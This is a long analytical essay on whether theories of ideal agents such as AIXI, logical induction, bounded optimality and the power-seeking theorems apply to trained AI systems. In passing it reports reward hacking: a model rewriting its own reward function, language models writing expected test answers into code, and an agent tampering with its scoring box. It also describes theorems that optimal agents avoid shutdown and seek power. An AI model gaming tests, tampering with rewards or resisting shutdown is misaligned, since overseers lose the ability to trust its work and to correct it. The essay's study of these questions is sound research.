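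Genewein and colleagues' inference about current AI starts from the part of AIXI that predicts. Recent theoretical work, including Kim and Lee's, suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does with little or no added planning. Developers train language models to predict huge amounts of text, and in theory this kind of training approaches universal prediction as the models and the range of data grow. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the present approach could perhaps reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". They describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

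They also acknowledge the gap between theory and practice. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force need very rapidly increasing computing power for steady gains in intelligence, and deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern combustion engine. They also accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in ours.

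The comparison with thermodynamics makes the theory seem slightly more useful than it is. Engineers can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, so they know how much room for improvement is left. Nobody can calculate the score of AIXI or of a current model, and both scores would change with the reference machine. The ideal supports the claim that there is room above human intelligence, but developers cannot use it to measure how far into that room a new model has advanced.

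## Whether to set limits on computing aside

Alexander and Hutter both give their agents all the computing power they need. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how limits on computing relate to intelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, argued that theorists should first solve a problem for an unlimited computer, because anyone who can't do that doesn't yet understand the problem. The computer scientist Pei Wang holds that intelligence is a way of coping with limits, so a theory that removes them is about something other than intelligence.

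### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that there was a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last. In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this argument amazingly sophisticated for its time and "entirely wrong". A machine cannot know what its opponent will do, but it can have a rule for answering every possible move.

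In 1950, Claude Shannon described a rule for playing perfect chess that ignores limits on computing. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it works backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no real computer could finish. He also described a practical program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By then programmers had added several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

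Yudkowsky calls Shannon's first program an *unbounded solution*, meaning one that would work on a computer of physically impossible size. A practical solution may still be decades away once someone has an unbounded one. Poe had no unbounded solution, so he was confused about what the program had to do, and a faster machine would not have helped him. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon found the answer more easily mainly because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had by then worked out what computation is.

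Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, turned this idea into a way of choosing research problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). His test was to ask what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. By contrast, Soares thought researchers already knew how to solve computer vision and conversation by brute force. If a box shows pictures, asks questions and scores the answers, a length-limited version of AIXI would learn to answer well. (The box has to be indestructible, or the program may find that the best plan is to break it open and change the score.)

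A program whose goal is to make diamond receives no outside score for how much it has made, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. But the hypotheses in a brute-force search are opaque programs that only predict observations. The diamond-making program also has to keep the same goal if it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares concluded that some basic concepts were missing and that more computing power could not supply them.

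Soares wanted these concepts mainly for safety. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One resulting circuit used its own tracks as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would never have revealed this. Soares argued that testing alone would be even less adequate for machines smarter than people, so their designers need to understand how the search works.

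Yudkowsky admits that the method has pitfalls. Nobody can run the programs, so some mistakes go unnoticed. A theorist can also simplify away the confusing part of the problem. For example, an agent with unlimited computing power could check a successor by simulating it exactly, but then the agent would have to be larger than the successor, and the original problem was how to trust a successor at least as capable as the agent. Yudkowsky says one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. His remedy is to write down what the easy solution left out and make it a new requirement.

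### Logical induction

One of the questions Soares listed in 2015 was how an ideal reasoner would handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an answer that is probably the best example of what unbounded analysis can achieve.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since in standard logic any statement implies a true one. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, stated in terms of probability.

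Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow process proves a few more theorems, and traders look at the prices and place orders. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. A *logical inductor* is a market that no fast trader can exploit, where "fast" means that the trader computes its orders in polynomial time, a standard definition.

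Traders can correct the market without knowing what a sentence means. If a share in a sentence costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents. One of the shares must pay $1, so the trader gains 20 cents. A market that kept mispricing sentences this way would lose money forever, so a logical inductor has to stop doing it.

The algorithm for setting the prices is surprisingly short:

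1. Each day it adds another trader to a pool, limits how much each trader can lose, and gives smaller stakes to traders further down the list.
2. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the whole pool can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and half as much each day after that.
3. The pool's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the pool containing it could too, so no trader can.

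Suitable prices always exist because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. This holds even for paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 or above, no price would be stable. With smooth orders, there is a price between buying and selling at which they do neither.

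Garrabrant and colleagues prove that several useful properties follow from being unexploitable:

- **Consistency.** In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** Suppose that a very slow program always outputs an even number, and that this is provable for each input. The inductor learns to price "the output for input n is even" close to $1 by day n, even if running the program would take far longer.
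- **Sensible ignorance.** If nobody can quickly predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.
- **Self-trust.** The inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which Löb's theorem makes hard for agents that accept only proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues had collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians wanted from such a reasoner. Their algorithm has 12 of them, though they designed it for only two, being computable and being hard to exploit. The other ten followed from those two, which is good evidence that they found a natural definition.

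Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of logical inductors as "abysmal" and state that logical inductors are not for practical use. Nor can anyone calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could name, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. People could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price met these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence was provable. If it was unprovable, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can name the days.

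The algorithm also doesn't choose what to reason about, which Garrabrant and colleagues list among its limitations. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to every sentence in turn, but an agent with a minute to decide whether a bridge is safe needs to spend that minute on the bridge.

Ten years later, *Logical Induction* is still used in theoretical work that doesn't require anyone to run a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a way for an agent to estimate, before finding a proof, whether another agent will cooperate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses a similar idea, measuring the consistency of a language model by the profit a trader could make from its stated probabilities. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% in one wording and 50% in another, a trader who sells half a share at the first price and buys half at the second gains 10 cents whether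 or not the claim is true.

### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI made theoretical work of this kind its main focus in 2013, then moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would align AI with human interests in time. A few months later, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which did the theoretical work. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI employee explained that its leaders did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but thought it was good that the research existed. A network for former members of the team received only modest funding.

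Another employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. But MIRI did not return to its old focus. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports media appearances and six papers on technical governance.

None of this refutes unbounded analysis, since MIRI's leaders were worried about how long it would take to produce practical results. A theoretical breakthrough that takes another 47 years to become usable, as one did in chess, is of little use to people who expect dangerous machines much sooner.

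### Wang's view: the limits are the subject

Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed processing power, tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and some will be of kinds its designer never foresaw. A faster machine takes on harder problems, so it still has to choose what to think about.

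Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is based on a theory that starts from these limits. NARS gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence and equals w/(w + 1) after w observations. If NARS has seen ten swans and nine were white, "swans are white" gets a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91. After 1,000 swans, 900 of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief. NARS also ranks tasks and beliefs by priority, spends more time on the important ones, and forgets the least important when its memory is full. It does not attempt deductive closure.

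The "general" in AGI means different things to different theorists. Pei Wang's online introduction to AGI, updated in February 2026, explains that researchers count AIXI as general roughly because it can solve every computable problem, and NARS because it can *try* to solve every problem it can represent. It also gives the usual criticisms, that AIXI is unrealistic and that the idea behind NARS is vague and not fully formal. Wang and Goertzel write in their *Introduction* to a 2012 book on the theory of AGI that a general intelligence need not be absolutely correct or optimal.

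Much of what psychologists study disappears when a theorist removes the limits on computing. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observe that models with unlimited resources have no memory in the psychological sense, because they store their whole raw history and build a new model of the world from it at every step. Attention is a way to manage limited resources, so an unlimited agent doesn't need it. Nor does it need planning, which saves work by reusing the results of earlier searches, because it can start each search afresh. A model without limits is therefore a poor place to start studying these abilities, just as a frictionless plane, though useful for studying how bodies fall, is a poor place to start studying brakes.

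Unlimited computing also does not remove the other condition in Wang's definition, insufficient knowledge, because an agent must still acquire the knowledge it lacks. Potapov and colleagues argue that an unbiased agent would need far too many actions in the real world to learn what it needed, and might have to repeat the whole of evolution. They would still keep universal models, but propose adding perception, memory, attention and other cognitive functions as shortcuts that make a model faster without restricting what it can learn.

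Wang's definition cannot by itself settle whether to set limits on computing aside, because a critic can accept that an unlimited agent is not "intelligent" in Wang's sense and still want to know what it could and could not do. Wang needs to show that leaving out the limits gives theorists wrong answers to questions they care about, and there is a simple mathematical case in which it does.

### Bounded optimality

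The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people search until they find an option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too much information and calculation. He called this *satisficing*. Someone selling a house may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, rather than estimate the chance of every future offer. Simon thought a theory of rational choice should describe sensible procedures for deciding as well as good decisions.

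The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise in 1995 with their definition of *bounded optimality*. Their ideal is the best program for a particular machine:

l* = arg max{l in L(M)} V(Agent(l, M), E, U).

Here M is the machine, and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour of program l running on M, including any delay while it computes. E is the environment, U measures how good each outcome is, and V is the expected value of U. The program l* is the one whose behaviour has the highest expected value.

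For example, suppose a game-playing machine can run only two programs. A full search takes 8 seconds and finds a move worth 10 points. A quick rule takes 1 second and finds a move worth 7. Each second of delay subtracts 1 point from the score.

| Speed of the machine | Full search | Quick rule | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 − 8 = 2 | 7 − 1 = 6 | Quick rule |
| 7/3 times faster | 6.57 | 6.57 | Equal |
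| 8 times faster | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 − 0.125 = 6.875 | Full search |
| Unlimited | 10 | 7 | Full search |

A theorist who ignored the limits on computing would choose the full search, which is the wrong choice on the original machine. The right choice changes when the machine is 7/3 times as fast as the original, so a theorist can vary speed in the model as a physicist varies the coefficient of friction. The example also partly supports the unbounded camp, because the ideal ranking is correct for every machine above that speed.

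How soon a real machine reaches that point depends on how quickly the work grows. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 30. If the full search took 240 seconds instead of 8 and still found a move worth 10, it would beat the quick rule only on a machine about 80 times faster than the original. If it took 7,200 seconds, the machine would have to be 2,400 times faster. A search to the end of every game would not beat the quick rule on any machine people could build.

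An agent that chose its own program would spend time on the choice. If choosing took half a second on the original machine, the agent would score 5.5 with the quick rule instead of 6. It might then need to decide whether choosing was worth the time, and so on. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having the designer choose the program before the agent's time starts to count.

Defining the ideal agent as the best program for a given machine does not remove idealisation entirely. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit programs, so a designer who wanted to be certain of finding the best one might need unlimited computing power. The best program can also change with every new chip. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, under which a program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it matches the original machine's best program on all sufficiently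 hard problems.

The looser standard is useful, for example, when the deadline is unknown. Suppose that a program works well only if it is given its time limit in advance. The designer can run it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and use the answer from the last finished run when time runs out. That run always had more than a quarter of the total time, so on a machine four times faster, this arrangement does at least as well as a program that was given the deadline, provided that longer runs never give worse answers.

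Psychologists have applied the same idea to people under the name *resource rationality*. When people estimate a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number, their estimates tend to stay too close to that number, although a theory of unlimited reasoners implies no such bias. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues explain the bias as the result of a series of mental adjustments. Each adjustment improves the estimate but takes time, so stopping early may be the best policy. On their account, the bias should grow when people lose more by taking longer and shrink when they lose more by being wrong, which experimenters can check.

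### Does unlimited computing raise the wrong questions?

Readers put several of these objections to Soares in the comments on his 2015 post. One, jacob_cannell, compared modern AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and engineers judge new techniques by trying them. He suggested that unlimited computing could make a problem harder, because an agent that looked very far into the future would face an enormous number of possibilities. Soares replied that an agent with too much computing power can always leave some of it unused. He added that he did not expect exact solutions and would gladly accept a statistical account of how a machine could build its model of the world.

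Kaj Sotala made a more damaging objection. He accepted that extra computing power might not make a problem harder, but thought that assuming it "might direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". He applied this to the diamond machine's difficulty with carbon atoms. An unlimited agent could replace all its models with a single one at the level of fundamental physics, and would then have to find diamond in it. A limited agent would build several models to serve goals it already had, and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision was worth the time. It would never have a single true model in which carbon atoms might go missing. Its designers would instead have to keep the models correctly linked, a problem Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve anyway.

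Sotala's objection works against this example, but it does not show that unbounded analysis always misleads. Yudkowsky already warned against simplifying away the confusing part of a problem, and he could treat the need for several models as one more requirement. The two sides would then disagree only about how often limits on computing are the confusing part.

Another commenter pointed out that agents with unlimited computing run into paradoxes when they reason about each other, and recommended starting with strictly finite machines and treating the infinite case as a limit. Norton gives physicists similar advice. But a time bound alone is not enough, as AIXItl showed.

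Logical induction only partly supports each side. It began as a question about ideal reasoning and led to an algorithm and many theorems, which is what Soares hoped for. But it works only because Garrabrant and colleagues put a limit back in, so Wang's side could fairly claim some of the credit. If traders had unlimited time, one of them could work out a truth that the market had not yet learned and bet on it, and only a logically omniscient market would be safe. Restricting the traders to fast strategies sets a standard that a computable reasoner can meet.

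### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky is right that a problem with no solution on an unlimited computer has no practical solution either, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. But it does not follow that people have to find a solution for an unlimited computer before they can find a practical one. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it, and engineers can train a neural network to do something that nobody knows how to program.

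In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how a general AI builds its model of the world. He expected the programmer to explain an algorithm, rather than give an answer like "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The second answer is much closer to the truth about the leading systems of 2026. This is evidence against the idea that developers needed the missing theory to build highly capable machines, but weaker evidence against Soares's main claim, which was about making such machines reliable. He had already allowed that researchers could get far with neural networks before they understood them, and had included conversation among the problems that brute force could solve in principle.

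Better evidence for MIRI's side would be a problem that researchers couldn't solve in practice until somebody solved it for an unlimited computer, and then solved using methods that clearly came from that solution, as Deep Blue's search came from Shannon's. Logical induction has so far supplied only the theoretical solution. The practical one might be a training method, based on logical induction's trading scheme, that made a language model's probabilities more consistent than unrelated methods did.

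Wang's position would be stronger if a system designed around scarcity learned more from the same data and computing power than one designed to approximate an unlimited ideal. NARS has not been shown to do this. Large language models are far better at practical tasks, but they also use vastly more data and computing power, so comparing them with NARS is hardly fair. A fairer test would give both kinds of system the same chip, memory and hours of experience, then set them tasks that neither designer had seen.

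## Whether trained AI systems resemble ideal agents

Developers build the leading AI systems by training neural networks, first to predict text and then with rewards for good answers. They do not write down an ideal agent and approximate it. Several critics therefore doubt that theorems about ideal agents apply to what training produces. Unlike Wang's, their objection would hold even with unlimited computing power, because a network could have that power and still not pursue any single goal.

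### Services and realism about rationality

The usual picture of advanced AI is a single rational mind pursuing a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traces this picture to an idealised model of human decision-makers and proposes thinking of AI as a growing collection of services instead. Each service performs a task such as translation, and one of them develops new services. Together they could do everything a general agent could, but the collection would not be equivalent to an agent that maximises one quantity, even if each service were. For example, a translation program and a chess program may each maximise a score without the pair maximising any single score.

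Drexler also argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over services. This claim has held up poorly, since companies now use general-purpose agents widely, even for AI research. But people mostly give these agents limited tasks, and many agents and people contribute to each new model, which is fairly close to what Drexler described.

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described an assumption he saw behind much of the theory of ideal agents, which he called *realism about rationality*. It holds that intelligence is more like momentum, which a short equation defines, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on the details of an organism and its surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, we may learn little about the machines people build from the limiting case of a perfectly intelligent agent.

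One commenter replied with a story about two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets move in circles because the circle is the simplest shape, and the second insists that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Ngo answered that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise. He thought that people who want to know what makes start-ups succeed do better with experiments than with elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

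The argument resumed in the discussion of *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025), which defends theoretical work on agents. Altair found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant, since powerful agents do not exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about future machines. The critic also quoted Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Another commenter, aysja, listed foundational ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. These are good examples, but both ideas could still have failed later, when people tested relativity by observation and built computers.

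Abram Demski took a middle position. He thought rationality might well be as messy as fitness, but pointed out that biology still has a theory of evolution, and that a comparable theory of agents would be worth having. The reply was that such a theory would give only rough predictions, and that engineers need precise ones to build on. Ngo now endorses something close to the view he criticised.

### What rewards do in training

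Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that tries to obtain rewards. A reward during training changes the network so that the kind of action that led to it becomes more likely in similar situations. Turner therefore considers it misleading when textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, which makes a trained system sound like a small AIXI.

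Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but Alexander Turner sees no reason to expect it to do so, because training has not strengthened a tendency to press buttons. He calls a system a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. AIXI is a reward optimiser by definition, but he knows of no evidence that real training leads towards AIXI.

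Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects systems that get high rewards. Turner answers that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make this their main goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanied reward.

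*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. It was clearly not maximising its reward, which supports Turner's argument, but it was not doing what its designers wanted either.

Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a network directly towards the actions that earned more reward, without a separate model of the world. One critic objected that even these methods can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward internally. Turner has also conceded that language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their reasoning about rewards. He still thinks the evidence supports him, noting that a model in an Anthropic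 experiment rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the experiment nudged it towards doing so.

Language models often cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. Turner attributes this to gaming the task, not to a desire for the reward signal, but both explanations predict the same behaviour. OpenAI has designed a test to separate a model's regard for the grader from other motives. Researchers train a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one programming style and another authority prefers an incompatible one. The other authority may be the user, the company's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. If a model sided with the grader against all three, it would be hard to describe it as merely trying to do its job.

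### The Archimedean trap

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) assumes a closer connection between rewards and abilities than Turner does. He argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI, because its rewards are real numbers.

Real numbers have the *Archimedean property*, which means that a total that keeps growing by the same positive amount eventually exceeds any given number. Alexander generalises this to any infinite sequence of scores in which each score exceeds the last by at least a fixed positive amount r. Such a sequence must also eventually exceed any given number. If it did not, there would be a smallest number z that no score exceeded. Some score would then be greater than z − r, so the next would be greater than z, which is a contradiction.

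Real numbers cannot properly score an endless series of things in which each is significantly better than the last but all are significantly worse than something else. One of Alexander's examples is a series of mathematical theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, where each later theory adds the claim that the one before it is consistent. A further theory that adds the claim that all of these together are consistent is stronger than every theory in the series. Suppose an agent types out theories and earns applause according to their strength. No real-valued rewards could properly reflect the theories' relative strength, yet an AGI should be able to understand the task and attempt it.

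Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that very large rewards cannot replace infinite ones. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward, ω, on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, and nothing on other presses. An agent should always press blue, since one infinite reward is worth more than any number of ones.

If ω is replaced with 1,000,000, then after press 1,048,576 the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give 1,048,576 in the same time. The agent now does better by switching to red, which is the wrong choice in the original task. At one press a second, it would make this mistake after about 12 days.

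A designer could use a larger reward. With a reward of 10³⁰, an agent pressing once a second would keep to the blue button for far longer than the age of the universe. Any reward larger than the number of presses in the agent's life is enough. Alexander considers a similar proposal, in which the reward doubles along with the wait, and objects that it hard-codes the right answer into the rewards. Designers can do that for two buttons, but not for environments they don't fully understand. This objection is weaker against a single huge reward, which requires only an upper limit on how long the agent will run. The button example therefore depends on the assumption that the agent never stops.

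Alexander also gives a more practical example. In research on cancer treatment, a patient's death should be avoided no matter what, but an infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, so researchers have to choose an arbitrary finite one. This makes the penalty hard to set, but it does not show that the resulting system would lack general intelligence.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from limits on rewards to limits on abilities. A system can understand a task with infinite payoffs without having received one. For example, a language model can read a description of the two buttons and work out that blue is better, even though every reward in its training was a real number. If Turner is right that rewards shape a system's computations without becoming its goal, limits on what rewards can express need not limit what the system can think about.

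Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training the most capable language models, and real-valued rewards have evidently not prevented them from acquiring very broad abilities. But the models learned much of what they know by predicting text, so their success is not a clear counterexample to a claim about traditional reinforcement learning alone.

Alexander suggested two ways out of the trap. The first was to tell the agent which of two actions is preferable instead of giving it a number. Developers of language models often start with people's comparisons of two answers, but they commonly use these to train a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, which reintroduces real numbers. The second was to use a richer number system. Alexander thought the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, were the most promising, though he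 hesitated to call them practical.

### Why most optimal policies seek power

Many goals are easier to achieve with money, or by staying switched on. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue such things, whatever their final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for ideal agents.

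The model represents the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and the agent moves between them. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. In the main example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it cannot reverse its choice. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or switch between them. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them.

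*Power* here means the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts compared with the previous step's. E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the first factor converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward at every step. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers.

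Turner and colleagues defined "most" by shuffling rewards, so that their result would not depend on random rewards. For any assignment of rewards to states, they considered every way of rearranging the same rewards. An action tends to be optimal if it does better than the alternative in at least as many of these arrangements as it does worse.

Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward. It can stay for ever in any of four states: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. If shutdown has the highest reward of the four, swapping its reward with that of any other state gives an arrangement that favours staying on. So for every arrangement that favours shutdown, there are at least three that do not. The 2019 proof guaranteed only that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend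 To Seek Power*, raised this to three-quarters. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives, and they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Seeking power can waste time, so the theorem is not true by definition. In another example, one route keeps three destinations open and a second keeps two. With random rewards, the first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest.

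### From most reward functions to trained agents

Turner and colleagues qualified their results by noting that trained systems are rarely optimal, that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and that designers do not choose rewards at random. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner's doubts about the approach grew. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces a version of the paper with an added footnote, which states the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, but not in others.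 Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

He prefers the 2022 extension, which replaces optimality with *retargetability*. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to many others. Suppose an agent has four options, including shutdown. It picks the best one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It then shuts down 70% of the time if shutdown has the highest reward, and 10% of the time if another option does. Any of the four options can have the highest reward, so shutdown is still unlikely in three of the four cases. The theorem would not cover an agent that always did the same thing whatever its parameters, because that agent would not be retargetable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this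 work as extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

The extension answers the objection that real agents are imperfect, but it does not show which parameters training will produce. Thorstad focuses on this gap. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity. Drexler makes the related point that if an intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have one that extra power would not help it achieve.

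One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, more than 99% of the ways of shuffling the rewards make it optimal to go there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value such similar states similarly. But then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

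The second reply is surely right, and it shows that "most reward functions" has a definite meaning only after a theorist has decided what counts as a separate state. This dependence is much like AIXI's dependence on its reference machine.

Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if its values were shuffled. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he was never equally likely to end up with either set of values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

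This shows that the theorem cannot give the probability that a trained system will seek power. It still gives developers a reason to be careful, because staying switched on may well help a system achieve a goal that they specified badly or that training got wrong. How often this happens depends on how much control developers have over the goals that emerge, which cannot be determined by counting reward functions.

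### How consistent language models are

Ideal agents have consistent preferences, and researchers can test AI systems for this consistency. In 2025 work on what they call utility engineering, Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. An inconsistent model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no such scale allows. They found that larger models were more consistent.

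In a 2026 study of AI as a "hot mess", Hägele and colleagues had models attempt the same task repeatedly and divided their error into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance). Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has only bias. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its error is all variance. If a model answers 10 and 16 equally often, its average is 13, so the squared bias and the variance are both 9, and half of the error is random. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of a model's error its *incoherence*. They found that incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings.

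The two findings can both be true because they concern different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's stated preferences fit together, and a model with very orderly preferences could still make random mistakes in its work, as people often do. In addition, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a larger model reduces the squared bias from 9 to 1 and the variance from 9 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

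Neither study shows that language models are close to being ideal agents. A model may state consistent preferences without acting on them. Drexler points out that even trivial agents can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so finding a scale that fits a model's answers is weak evidence that it is pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues' results count against the expectation that systems become more like ideal agents simply by growing larger. Their measure is also the closest so far to a general measure of how far real AI systems depart from the ideal, but it varies with the task and the length of the reasoning, so a single number for each model would not be enough.

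## What changes when determinism and computability are relaxed

Alexander's AGI always gives the same output after the same history of inputs, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Most of this apparent conflict with the determinism assumption disappears once the history includes everything the program receives.

### The seed as an input

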